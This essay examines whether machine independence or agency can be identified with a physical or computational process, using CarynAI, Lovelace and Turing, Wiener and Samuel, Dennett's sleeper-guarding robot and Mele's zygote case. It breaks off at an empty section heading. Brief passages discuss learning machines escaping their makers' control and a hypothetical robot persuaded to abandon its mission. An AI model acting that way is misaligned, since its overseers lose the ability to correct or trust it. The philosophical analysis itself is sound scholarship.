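# Independence as a Criterion for Machine Agency: Can It Be Identified with a Physical or Computational Process?

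## Agents, representations and what independence is supposed to add

In philosophy, an agent is a system whose actions are its own and not only effects that pass through it. Someone who posts a letter is an agent, but the flap of the letterbox is not. Machines are harder to classify because many of them move or speak while representing someone else. A puppet moves as its puppeteer moves it, a recording repeats a singer, and a chatbot can imitate a named person. Writers on the subject often hold that a machine is an agent if it acts independently, and that otherwise it merely carries out or depicts someone else's agency. Philosophers disagree about whether this independence is a definite process that an engineer could find in a machine or build into one.

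CarynAI, a chatbot version of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie, is a convenient test case. In May 2023 Marjorie was selling conversations with it for a dollar a minute. She and her developers, the company Forever Voices, had combined 2,000 hours of her YouTube videos with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, according to Sternlicht (2023), in *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users*. A test version brought in $71,610 from 1,000 users in its first week. The philosophers Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, describe CarynAI as an interactive representation of Marjorie.

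CarynAI soon became less like Marjorie and produced a good deal of sexual talk, which she told Sternlicht had surprised her and the developers. Sternlicht was not sure whether to believe this, since sexual talk was an obvious draw for many users. Henrickson and Carlon report in The Conversation (2024) that Marjorie sold the rights to a second company, BanterAI, whose version was meant to be friendlier and less romantic but also played along with users' darker fantasies. She ended it in early 2024, feeling that she no longer controlled her persona.

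Suppose CarynAI sent a user an explicit message. The message might have been an inaccurate depiction of Marjorie speaking, CarynAI's own act, or both, just as an actor playing Napoleon depicts Napoleon but is also speaking. How far the message departs from Marjorie's real habits does not settle the question, because a portrait with the wrong nose is still a portrait. For CarynAI's replies to be its own acts, it would have to produce them as an actor speaks lines, rather than as a film of the actor reproduces them, since a film shows someone speaking but does not itself speak.

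*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) borrows a related distinction from the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier. Subjective simulation requires someone who pretends to do something, as an actor does, while objective simulation, such as a computer model of a storm, does not. If CarynAI was an objective simulation, one can still ask whether the conversation it simulated was also real. Symons and Abumusab think it implausible to deny that people really converse with chatbots, and they conclude that a chatbot counts, at least minimally, as a participant. That conclusion is open to doubt, because a telephone call is also a real conversation and nobody counts the handset as a participant. The comparison is imperfect, since Marjorie was not at the other end of the conversation, but it shows that a conversation can be real without settling whose words the replies are.

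The contrast is older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a person as someone whose words or actions are considered "either as his own, or as representing the words ...". He traced the word to the Latin *persona*, an actor's mask or disguise. His phrasing leaves unclear whether an act is a person's own because of some fact about that person or because others consider it so. Legal usage can confuse readers, because in law an agent is someone who acts for another. As *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, a legal agent extends the legal personality of the principal, while computer scientists use the word for a tool that extends what people can do. Neither use settles who owns the act. An estate agent, for example, negotiates the sale of a house in person but does so on the owner's behalf.

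### Independent of what?

"Independent" is incomplete until one says what the machine is independent of. It may be independent of its surroundings, its operator (whoever is running, prompting or configuring it now), or its maker (whoever designed, programmed or trained it). If it imitates somebody, it may also be independent of the person it represents.

Simple devices show that a thing can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Once released, a wind-up tin duck walks without an operator and is largely indifferent to its surroundings, so it will walk off the edge of a table. But its maker fixed every step by cutting the gears. A string puppet depends on its operator for each movement, while its carver does not determine what it does in a particular performance. If the puppet represents a politician, it can also do things the politician never would. This gives it considerable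 independence from the person it represents but does not make it any more of an agent.

A thermostat can run for months with no operator in the house. It represents nobody, its maker fixed the rule it follows, and it depends on its surroundings at every moment, since the room's temperature determines when the boiler starts. Yet the computer scientists Poole and Mackworth, whose textbook Symons and Abumusab quote, list thermostats as agents alongside worms, dogs and countries. Whether or not that list is right, if the thermostat has any better claim to agency than the duck, it is because the thermostat responds to the room. Independence of one's surroundings therefore cannot mean being unaffected by them.

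CarynAI gives a different result for each sense of independence. It departed from Marjorie. Its makers claim that it surprised them, but surprise is weak evidence of independence, because the maker of a die cannot predict its rolls either. It depended heavily on its users. The Conversation article describes it as almost wholly subservient to them, although it also initiated some of the sexual exchanges.

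Technical definitions of autonomy often leave the meaning of "independence" open. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, published in the philosophy journal *Diametros*, Tomczyk (2024) discusses a definition from AI research under which a system is autonomous if it can independently change its states and the rules that govern those changes. Tomczyk complains that people who hold this view "seldom trouble themselves with specifying how this “independence” is to be understood".

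The complaint has some force even against careful writers. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define autonomy as the exercise of capacities such as planning and learning more or less without external control or intervention, which sounds like independence from an operator. They also describe AI outputs as growing independent of the human data used to build the system, which is nearer to independence from a maker. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and arrived at entirely novel moves. But AlphaZero played to win because its makers had made winning the goal. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre's argument that current AI agents do not direct themselves because others assign their goals. A program can therefore be independent in how it plays even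 though others set its goal.

### Identifying a property with a process

To identify independence with a process is to claim that they are the same thing, not just that they occur together. Mercury rises in a thermometer as a room warms, but the height of the mercury is not the temperature, since the room would stay warm if the thermometer broke. In the kinetic theory of gases, the temperature of a gas has a much closer connection to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

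If we treat a gas as a large number *N* of small particles bouncing off the walls of a container, Newton's mechanics relates its pressure *P* and volume *V* to the mean kinetic energy *E* of a particle: *PV* = (2/3)*NE*. Measurements on dilute gases give another relation, *PV* = *NkT*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is a constant. Both relations hold if *E* = (3/2)*kT*. Philosophers call such a link between two theories a bridge law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* sets out the account of reduction given by Ernest Nagel, who came to hold that bridge laws can state identities. On that reading, the temperature of the gas and the mean kinetic energy of its particles are the same thing. The identity also helps explain why gas in a sealed jar presses harder when heated, since its molecules strike the walls harder and more often, and why heat flows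 from hot to cold, since fast molecules pass energy to slow ones.

Only the disordered motion of molecules from place to place counts toward a gas's temperature, as HyperPhysics' *What is Temperature?* specifies; otherwise a jar of gas would get hotter whenever the train carrying it sped up. The philosopher Paul Needham argues that gas temperature does not reduce to mean molecular energy at all once the underlying theory contains all the conditions it needs. Most philosophers still use the example to show what a successful identification would look like.

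If independence were identical with some physical or computational process, a machine in which that process ran would really be independent. Reduction in the ordinary sense leaves the reduced thing real, though it does not exist "over and above" what it reduces to, as J.J.C. Smart put it. Elimination drops the thing without identifying it with anything, as chemists did with phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, when they adopted the oxygen theory of combustion.

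The main obstacle to identifying independence with a physical or computational process is multiple realisability, the possibility that many different processes produce one property. Polger (2024) points out in *Multiple Realizability* that water can be identified with H2O because all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Memory is probably multiply realised, since humans rely on the hippocampus for it and bees on quite different structures called mushroom bodies. Hilary Putnam made the argument from multiple realisability famous in the 1960s with the example of pain. If mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain through different physical states, then pain is not identical with any one of those states. The argument could also apply to independence, because quite different processes might produce it in a bacterium, a person and a language model.

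One way out is to identify independence with a computation rather than with hardware, since the same software runs on many machines. Putnam later argued that this approach fails for mental states too, because systems in different computational states can share a mental state. David Lewis instead restricted each identity to one kind of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates his reply with temperature, which is mean molecular energy in a gas but something else in a solid or a plasma, and which even a vacuum can have, though it contains no molecules. By the same reasoning, independence could be one process in cells and another in software, but we would then have to say what makes both of them independence. Physicists can explain what makes different processes temperature, because two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they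 touch, whatever they are made of, but nobody has an equally settled test for independence.

### Four questions for any candidate

Anyone who proposes that independence is a particular process should be able to answer these questions:

- Does anything that is plainly only a representation have it?
- Does anything that is plainly an agent lack it?
- Can one specify it without first deciding what the agent is?
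- Does it explain why the acts are the system's own?

Running without intervention is not enough for independence, because a film projector can run untouched for two hours and what it shows is still only a depiction. A stricter definition, such as choosing one's final goals free of all outside influence, excludes too much. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whose remarks Facal also records, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. Checking a definition this way works only with cases that people already agree about, such as an adult human or a recording, so the thermostat and CarynAI can't be used.

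A specification of independence must not presuppose the agent, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Defining independence as control from within, for example, requires a boundary between inside and outside. CarynAI involved a model from OpenAI, material from Marjorie, the work of Forever Voices and an account on the messaging service Telegram. The company's choices control the system from outside if the boundary encloses only the model, but if it encloses the whole service, including staff, the system controls itself, even though the machinery is the same. A proposal cannot simply borrow the right boundary from elsewhere. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of liability, treats as unsolved both what separates one AI agent from another and when an agent persists over time.

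A process might also match agency in every agreed case without explaining what makes an act the agent's own. People and dogs have a metabolism, while portraits, puppets and recordings do not. But a dog's metabolism does not explain why fetching a stick is the dog's own act. Someone who thinks agency arises from self-maintenance has to show how, as kinetic theory does when it derives the behaviour of a warm gas from the motion of its molecules.

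### Three possible answers

Independence may be identical with a physical or computational process, either the same one in every system or a different one for each kind of system. If so, an engineer with full access to CarynAI could have established whether its replies were its own acts, and its users' impressions would have been irrelevant.

Independence may instead be real but not reducible to any process. Non-reductive physicalists hold a similar view of the mind, on which every occurrence of a mental state is a physical event, but kinds of mental state don't match kinds of physical event. Some appeals to emergence, weak or strong, are attempts at this sort of answer. On this view, there would be a fact about whose acts CarynAI's messages were, but no single process would amount to that fact.

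On another view, which Tomczyk attributes to Daniel Dennett, observers assign autonomy to a system in order to explain and predict what it does, and it is pointless to ask whether that autonomy is authentic. A user who predicts CarynAI best by treating it as a companion with wishes need not contradict an engineer who predicts it best by treating it as a text generator. Symons and Abumusab object that users' opinions cannot settle what a chatbot is, since people readily attribute too much agency to the things around them. This objection has less force against Dennett than against an appeal to mere opinion, because a way of describing a system can predict well or badly regardless of what its users believe.

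Specialists still disagree about whether current AI systems are agents. At the May 2026 symposium that Facal reports on, Anandi Hattiangadi denied that large language models are agents in any meaningful sense, and Xabier Barandiaran suggested that current AI is intelligence without agency. Sebo preferred to distinguish levels of agency rather than ask whether AI systems are "really" agents.

The answer matters first for blame. Symons and Abumusab argue that when a Tesla crashes on autopilot, one has to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before dividing responsibility between the driver and the developers. Anti-lock brakes adjust the pressure on each wheel too quickly for conscious thought, and the driver is not morally responsible for those adjustments, but nobody blames the brakes either. AbuMusab argues in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents* that agency is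 necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, since infants and animals act but people do not normally hold them morally responsible. If CarynAI's messages were its own acts, that alone would not make it guilty of anything. It would be harder to maintain that Marjorie had said those things, but she and the companies would still have to answer for offering the service.

Moral status concerns what others may do to a system. Marjorie thought that some of what users wrote to CarynAI would have been illegal had they sent it to a real person. If the bot only depicted her, she is the most obvious person they may have wronged. If it was an agent in its own right, they may also have wronged the bot, though the case for that is perhaps weak. Sebo connects moral status less with goal-directed behaviour than with beliefs, desires and the capacity to reflect on them. A system could lack all of these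 and still be independent of its operator, its maker and the person it represents.

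## Thought experiments about machines and their makers

Every machine has a maker, and many people infer that whatever a machine does is really its maker's doing. If they are right, no machine can be an agent, however long it runs unattended. Philosophers and engineers have tested this inference by imagining machines, and sometimes people, whose makers determine their behavior to varying degrees.

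### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any new truth.

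Lovelace thought the engine could work out a formula that nobody had worked out before, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. One of her examples was the Moon's orbit. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its disturbances, but fourteen differed in sign from one calculator to another and only 101 agreed exactly. People would supply the method, and the engine would remove the errors of arithmetic by doing work that human brains could not perform reliably.

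Turing (1950) answered several versions of Lovelace's objection. One version claims that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserved no credit. He answered that finding something surprising takes such an act whether the source is a man, a book or a machine. He traced the critic's mistake to the assumption that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. This assumption also matters to later arguments about emergence.

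This does little to refute Lovelace, who had already accepted that the engine would produce unknown results. Turing's better replies began with the point that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, Lovelace's could have done so with the right program. He also asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

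Turing proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one to simulate an adult's, and then educating it. He had tried this with rewards and punishments and taught one machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment really successful. If such a machine learned chess, its maker would know how to order it to learn but might not know how to order it to play the way it had learned to. Lovelace's description would then apply to the machine's learning rule but not to its chess playing.

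A critic can answer that the maker still fixed the learning rule. Turing granted that some rules in a learning machine never change, and said that learning alters only humbler rules that hold temporarily. The unchanging rules determine what counts as an improvement, so the maker keeps a good deal of influence. The comparison with pupils shows that what a pupil does is not automatically the teacher's doing, but it does not show that a machine is more like a pupil than like a gramophone record, which also owes its contents to what somebody impressed on it.

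### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Ten years later, the same disagreement arose over a real learning machine. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) was IBM's program for playing checkers (draughts).

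A simple game-playing program scores each legal move by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to calculate which weights would best have separated won games from lost ones, then plays on with them. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

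Wiener based his argument on the speed of machines as well as their skill. Over a limited range, machines act much faster than people. People may eventually be able to understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished. Human control works by feedback, so someone who cannot follow what a machine is doing does not know when to switch it off. Wiener concluded that learning machines escape the completely effective control of their makers and show originality both in their tactics and in the weights they settle on.

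Arthur Samuel, the engineer who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* preserves the core of his reply, which comes to these claims:

- A machine has no will.
- Nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.
- The intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or else subsidiary intentions derived from those by rules the programmer specified.
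- It can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
- Anyone who believes otherwise believes in magic, or believes that human will is an illusion and human action equally mechanical.

Samuel's claim about what people put in is ambiguous. If "put in" covers everything that follows from the program and the games it plays, the claim is true, but it would be equally true of a human brain that worked by fixed laws. If it covers only what the programmer wrote, Samuel's own program is a counterexample, because he did not write the weights it used to beat him. An essay in The American Scholar later defended Lovelace's view by arguing that a computer "preserves our thoughts in executable form", but Samuel had no thought about those particular weights for the program to preserve.

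His point about subsidiary intentions is stronger. If the program gives up a piece to win two, it does so because Samuel set it to win. But this explains where the intention came from and leaves open whose it is. A clerk who follows her employer's filing rules intends to open a particular drawer, while her employer, who has never heard of the drawer, has no such intention. Samuel would presumably reply that the clerk has a will and the program has none. That may be so, but then his argument depends entirely on his first claim, and he gave no account of what a will is.

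The choice between magic and illusion also leaves out a view many philosophers hold, that human actions follow natural laws and people still will them. On that view, the question is which law-governed processes count as willing.

Wiener did not credit machines with purposes of their own. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles, and a war machine that wins a nominal victory on points at the cost of national survival. Both machines pursue exactly the goal someone gave them, so Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In a 1952 paper quoted in Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he had denied that the danger lay in "an independent will", and in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* he said that it was essentially human intellectual laziness.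 Samuel concluded in retrospect that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified, but he was judging how much harm computers did, not whose intentions they carried out.

The two men could therefore both have been right. Wiener showed that a machine can be independent of its maker in the sense that the maker may not understand it or be able to correct it in time, while Samuel's claim was about where its aims come from. Being beyond control is not enough to make something an agent, since a lorry whose brakes have failed is also beyond its driver's control. Wiener came closest to a claim about agency when he compared machines with slaves and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. But Wiener did not argue that the checkers program had wishes of its own, as the slave did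 before anyone gave him orders.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

Daniel Dennett devised a case in the 1980s in which the maker is alive but can do nothing. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. A fixed shelter couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

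You will be unconscious for four centuries, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and yours must be able to judge when to compete with them for fuel and when to ally with them. Its ultimate goal is to preserve you, but it sets subsidiary goals as circumstances change. Some of these may occupy it for a century, and some may be ill-advised. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different cause.

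Dennett used the robot to argue against a doctrine that he attributed to John Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, among others. The doctrine concerns intentionality, the property of being about something, which thoughts and sentences have. According to this doctrine, human thoughts have intentionality in their own right, while artefacts have only derived intentionality. An encyclopedia, for example, is about the world because people write and read it.

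The coin checker in an American drinks machine fits the doctrine well. Its makers built it to accept quarters. In Panama the same mechanism would accept quarter-balboas, which for years had the same size, weight and metal, and an American quarter would count as a dud. Nothing inside the device would have changed, so what it detects depends on what its owners use it for. By the same reasoning, the robot only behaves as if it planned and decided, and any aims it has are really yours.

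Dennett replied that the reasoning applies to humans as well. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines, shaped by natural selection to carry genes into the future. If design for another's benefit makes the robot's aims derived, human aims are derived too. Yet people can decide not to have children, and that is hardly a decision their genes made for them. So either the doctrine is wrong about the robot, or it implies that our aims aren't our own either.

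Dennett concluded that nothing has original intentionality, and that when two interpretations of a thought are equally well supported, there is no deeper fact about what it means. One can accept the comparison without going that far. It is enough to accept that a person's aims can come from elsewhere and still be her own.

Dennett acknowledged that the two cases differ. Genes cannot reason or represent anything, and natural selection has no foresight. Genes have no aims in any literal sense, so human aims cannot belong to them. The sleeper, however, did want protection, so the robot's aims could belong to the sleeper. This kind of difference matters in similar cases. For example, a face-shaped cliff is a portrait if a sculptor carved it, but not if wind wore it into that shape. Dennett's comparison therefore refutes the claim that borrowed aims can never be one's own, but it leaves open whether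 aims borrowed from another agent can be.

Dretske suggested to Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality through learning, but that engineers could not build one that had it at the moment of creation. A robot's states would gain functions that nobody had assigned as it responded to its surroundings during its first years of service. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period and what follows, and that any such line would be arbitrary.

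Dretske also denied that there could be unlearned beliefs. Dennett's counterexample was the newly hatched cuckoo, which looks for other eggs in the nest and tries to roll them over the edge, though nobody has taught it to. The cuckoo itself pushes out the eggs, whether or not it understands why. So an act can be a creature's own even if the creature never learned it.

Disloyalty is a poor criterion for agency. A robot that abandoned its sleeper may look more like an agent because it would no longer be carrying out the sleeper's wishes, but a loyal robot would weigh risks and choose allies with the same machinery. If the disloyal robot's choices are its own, it is hard to see why the loyal robot's would not be.

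### Puppets, gun traps and a designed embryo

Susan Wolf's perfect android suggests the opposite conclusion. It looks and behaves like a human being, but its programmer determines its every act, choice and thought, and stays connected to it to program its responses from moment to moment. Wolf compares the programmer and the android to an author and a character, or to a magician and a person whose mind and body the magician completely controls.

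She distinguishes reactive attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, which we take towards one another, from the objective attitude that a mechanic takes towards a car. She concludes that only the objective attitude would fit the android. It may choose what it does, but it chooses only as its programmer has arranged, so it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of someone else.

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a philosophy teaching text, objects that Wolf's programmer is actually an operator. To keep up the pretence, the programmer would need to receive whatever the android saw and heard and send back instructions, much as a pilot steers a remote-controlled submarine. Resenting the android would then be appropriate, since it would amount to resenting the operator. If the operator were a brain in a vat with no other means of seeing or acting, the android would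 practically be its body.

If the objection is right, the android shows that constant operation by someone else can make an act that person's. It shows nothing about a machine whose maker has walked away. For that the same text tells a story about Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs a gun with strings and pulleys to shoot anyone who opens his door. Ted later replaces the trap with an armed robot that scans faces and compares them with a database of friends. The robot adds a face whenever Ted opens the door and speaks normally with a visitor. One day the regular postman is ill, and it kills his substitute. Ted belongs in a secure hospital, and both the trap and the robot belong on the scrap heap. The text draws out a general argument:

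1. Every agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that someone has designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine must have a designer and a program.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

According to the text, neither learning nor surprising behaviour gives a machine agency of its own. A trained machine's agency derives from whoever gave out the rewards, and the designer gets the credit for any surprising behaviour.

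Ted's story makes the second premise attractive mostly by directing attention to blame. Suppose Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers and it had killed the postman. Nobody would blame the dog, but it would still have done the biting. Ted's robot, too, might act without being to blame. Ted's guilt also doesn't rule out a second agent, since a man who hires a killer and the killer himself are both guilty.

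Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), is a harder test because it keeps the designer but removes the operator and the machine. In a universe where every event follows from earlier events by fixed laws, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws and the complete state of the world to work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, she must assemble in a woman, Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, who has an ordinary upbringing and excellent self-control. Thirty years later Ernie deliberates, decides for reasons of his own, and does what Diana planned.

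Many people feel that Ernie is not free or responsible, because Diana designed him to do what he did. But in a deterministic universe, his life need not differ in any relevant way from that of someone whose zygote formed naturally. The conclusion is that if Ernie is not free, nobody in such a universe is. Mele did not endorse this conclusion but offered the argument as a challenge to compatibilists, who hold that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do.

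Dennett's robot and Mele's zygote thought experiments similarly assume that deliberate design makes no relevant difference. Dennett starts from our confidence that people have aims and extends it to a designed robot, while the zygote argument starts from our doubts about a designed person and extends them to everyone. The choice between these lines of reasoning depends on whether one trusts that confidence or those doubts more.

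The philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks Ernie's deliberation is his own. If the same zygote had formed in the usual way, Ernie would have had the same thoughts for the same reasons, and it is hard to see how someone's purpose thirty years earlier could make his deliberation any less his. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2017 that Ernie does differ from an ordinary person. They ask which earlier factor the act depends on most reliably across changed circumstances. For Ernie, that factor is Diana's intention, because she would have assembled a different zygote to get the same result if conditions had been different. For an ordinary person, even in a deterministic universe, nothing before birth has this role.

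Their proposal applies easily to machines, and it can count one act of a system as independent and another as not. AlphaZero's makers wanted it to win at chess and would have altered it if it had kept losing, so its winning depends on their intention much as Ernie's act depends on Diana's. An odd sacrifice in a particular game does not depend on their intention in this way. The drawback is that independence then depends partly on what the makers would have done, which nobody could discover by examining the machine alone.

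### History or present structure

Philosophers who think that Ernie owns his acts disagree about why. Harry Frankfurt thinks ownership depends on how a person's desires are arranged when she acts. A willing addict wants the drug and also wants that desire to move him, whereas an unwilling addict wishes it would not. On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter how either addict's desires came to be arranged that way. If this is right, an engineer could look for the corresponding arrangement in a running program and ignore who had written it.

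Mele's earlier story of two professors is an objection. Ann is industrious and Beth is easygoing. Their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth a copy of Ann's values overnight. The next morning Beth's desires are arranged just as Ann's are, and she starts working hard. Most readers hesitate to call her new devotion her own. Historical accounts explain this hesitation by the fact that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and revise her values. Another historical account, by Fischer and Mark Ravizza, requires that a person has come to take responsibility for the way she makes decisions.

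Ernie's case shows the limits of appealing to bypassing. Diana did not override any of his values, because he had none when she made him, and he formed them in the usual way as he grew up. He therefore meets any condition on an agent's history that rules out only interference with an existing person.

The choice between history and structure is more pressing for computers because they are easy to copy. Suppose an engineer copies a system that has learned for years and runs both versions on the same inputs. If independence depends only on present structure, the original and the copy are equally independent. If it depends on history, one must decide whether the years of learning are part of the copy's history. If they are not, two systems that run the same steps could differ in independence, so independence cannot be identical to the running process. Anyone who wants to identify independence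 with a process must then include the process that formed the system.

All these accounts concern freedom and responsibility, but even people who think Ernie is not responsible would say that he did it. Nobody would call his act a depiction of Diana, although she planned it in every detail.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned Lovelace's remark into a criterion in 2001. They were dissatisfied with Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because it encouraged programmers to write tricks. The programmers knew perfectly well that they were only trying to fool people. The new test therefore depends on what the maker knows. It involves an artificial agent *A*, its output *o* and its human architect *H*. *A* passes if it meets three conditions:

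- *A* produces *o*.
- *A* does so by a process it can repeat, and not by a fluke of the hardware.
- *H*, or someone with *H*'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how *A* produced *o* by appeal to *A*'s architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

Surprising the programmer is not enough to pass the test, because a programmer may fail to foresee a result and still be able to explain it afterwards, as Turing could when he discovered his mistake about a voltage. The test also handles canned replies well. If a chatbot tells a joke because *H* typed it into a file, *H* can say so, and the bot fails.

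But *H*'s ignorance is a fact about *H*. Suppose *A* passes on Monday, and on Tuesday *H* learns enough about *A*'s workings to explain the output. *A* now fails, though it is the same machine running the same program. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, could end a system's independence by understanding it, without changing the system. And if everyone who understood an old payroll program died, whether it passed would depend on whose knowledge one chose to count.

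"Cannot explain" is also hard to define. Given a complete record of a computation, *H* could in principle go through every step, and if that counts as an explanation, no digital machine would pass. If the explanation must instead be short and intelligible, very many outputs of a large neural network would pass, including plain mistakes. Research & Development World reports a related complaint from Mark Riedl, that the original test has no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator judges a creative work against constraints fixed beforehand. That is easier to apply, but it measures creative skill, not whether the work is the machine's own or its maker's.

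The problem is clearer in human cases. Diana can explain everything Ernie does, so he would fail the test with her as his maker. If a less talented goddess had made the same man by guesswork, he might pass. Similarly, a chess coach may understand exactly how her pupil found a winning move, but the move is still the pupil's. The test conflates being able to explain an output with having put it there, and only the second gives *H* a claim to have produced it.

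### Originating a result and acting independently

Lovelace's doubt about new truths no longer applies to computers in general. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, at most *n*^(1+o(1)) pairs could be exactly one unit apart, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number of about 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction, raising the exponent to about 1.014. Some commenters on *Dispatches* denied that AI had solved the problem at all, according to *On hope* (Aaronson, 2026).

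The refutation is nonetheless a clear case of origination. The problem was one of the central open questions in discrete geometry. Although the model drew on existing results from algebraic number theory, nobody knew the construction beforehand, so nobody could have put it into the model the way *H* puts a joke in a file.

This does not settle whether the refutation was an independent act. People had posed the problem and had built and trained the system. More importantly, things that are plainly not agents also produce novelties. Natural selection produced lungs, and Dennett held that the process involved no representation, although he spoke freely of Mother Nature's choices. Conversely, a child who copies out the seven times table originates nothing, but the writing is the child's act.

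Sawin began with the machine's construction, but his improvement was still his own. Relying on earlier work does not make the new work someone else's, and the same is true when a machine relies on the mathematics in its training data. This removes an objection to counting the refutation as the machine's act, but it gives no reason in favour of doing so.

The refutation also shows why an output's originality does not depend on whether anyone can explain how the machine produced it. Sawin understood the construction well enough to improve it, but that understanding does not reveal how the model found it. If engineers later traced the discovery through the network, the model would fail the Lovelace Test for that output, even though the construction would still have been new in May 2026.

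### How much an imagined case can prove

One clear counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute a general claim. Ernie and the disobedient robot are therefore useful against the claim that design by itself makes every later act the designer's. Thought experiments are much weaker at establishing what independence is. Dennett acknowledged this when he introduced his robot, which he offered to motivate his view, "if not substantiate" it.

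These cases are weak partly because their inventors can stipulate the thing in dispute. Wolf's android behaves exactly like a person. According to the teaching text, if its maker programmed it and then left it alone, the stipulated behavior already grants it every ability that makes us think people are responsible. Dennett says his robot "plans" and "learns" (the quotation marks are his) but does not describe the mechanisms. If the robot lost its memory, or if its planning were replaced with an enormous table of ready-made responses, opinions about it might change. We cannot learn from the story which of those parts, if any, made it independent.

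Judgements about such cases also shift with details that may not matter. An android's acts seem to be its programmer's if the programmer sends instructions every second, but not if the programmer left four hundred years ago. Intuitions are unclear when the maker sends a correction once a week. Many deployed AI systems fall in this middle range because their makers retrain them and their operators occasionally intervene. Classifying them would require a definition of independence that specifies which process to look for and how much outside control is allowed.

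## Definitions that name a process

A definition of independence should name a process that someone could look for in a machine. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several candidates. Most of these definitions are of agency or autonomy and don't use the word "independence", so readers have to work out from the examples what the system is independent of.

### Changing state without a stimulus

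Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders published a well-known definition in 2004, as part of an argument that machines could be moral agents. Symons and Abumusab summarise its conditions:

- Interactivity: the system responds to stimuli from its environment.
- Autonomy: it governs its behaviour independently of those stimuli.
- Adaptability: it changes its states, and the rules for moving between them, in the light of its successes and failures.

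The autonomy condition requires independence from one's surroundings and is easy to meet. A wind-up duck meets it by taking each step without an external stimulus. The duck is still not an agent under this definition, because it neither responds to its surroundings nor learns from experience.

Samuel's checkers program meets all the conditions. It answers its opponent's moves, it stops to recalculate its weights when nobody has moved, and the new weights improve its play. But whether it adapts depends on how one describes it. Someone who watches one game between two recalculations sees fixed weights, while someone who watches for twenty hours sees the program improve. A programmer reading the code sees a single fixed rule for adjusting the weights.

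Floridi and Sanders judge agency at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to describe a system by. Floridi illustrates this with wine. Someone judging a bottle attends to its taste, while someone ordering a case needs to know the maker, vintage and price. Symons and Abumusab likewise think that chatbots are best understood as agents at the level of conversation.

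Suppose a museum's talking figure of Abraham Lincoln starts a speech when a visitor approaches, switches speeches on a timer when the room is empty, and drops speeches that make visitors leave. This is a problem for the definition because the figure meets every condition at the level of what visitors can observe, yet it is a depiction of Lincoln. Defenders of the definition can reply that it is also an agent, since Lincoln wrote the speeches but the figure selects them. That reply is consistent, but the figure is then independent only of its surroundings and an operator, not of the museum, which decided that keeping visitors in the room counts as success.

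Defenders could also say that the figure is an agent at the visitor's level but not at the level of its wiring. That reply makes the definition very hard to refute, because anyone who dislikes a verdict can change the level.

### A gliding bird and a drifting cloud

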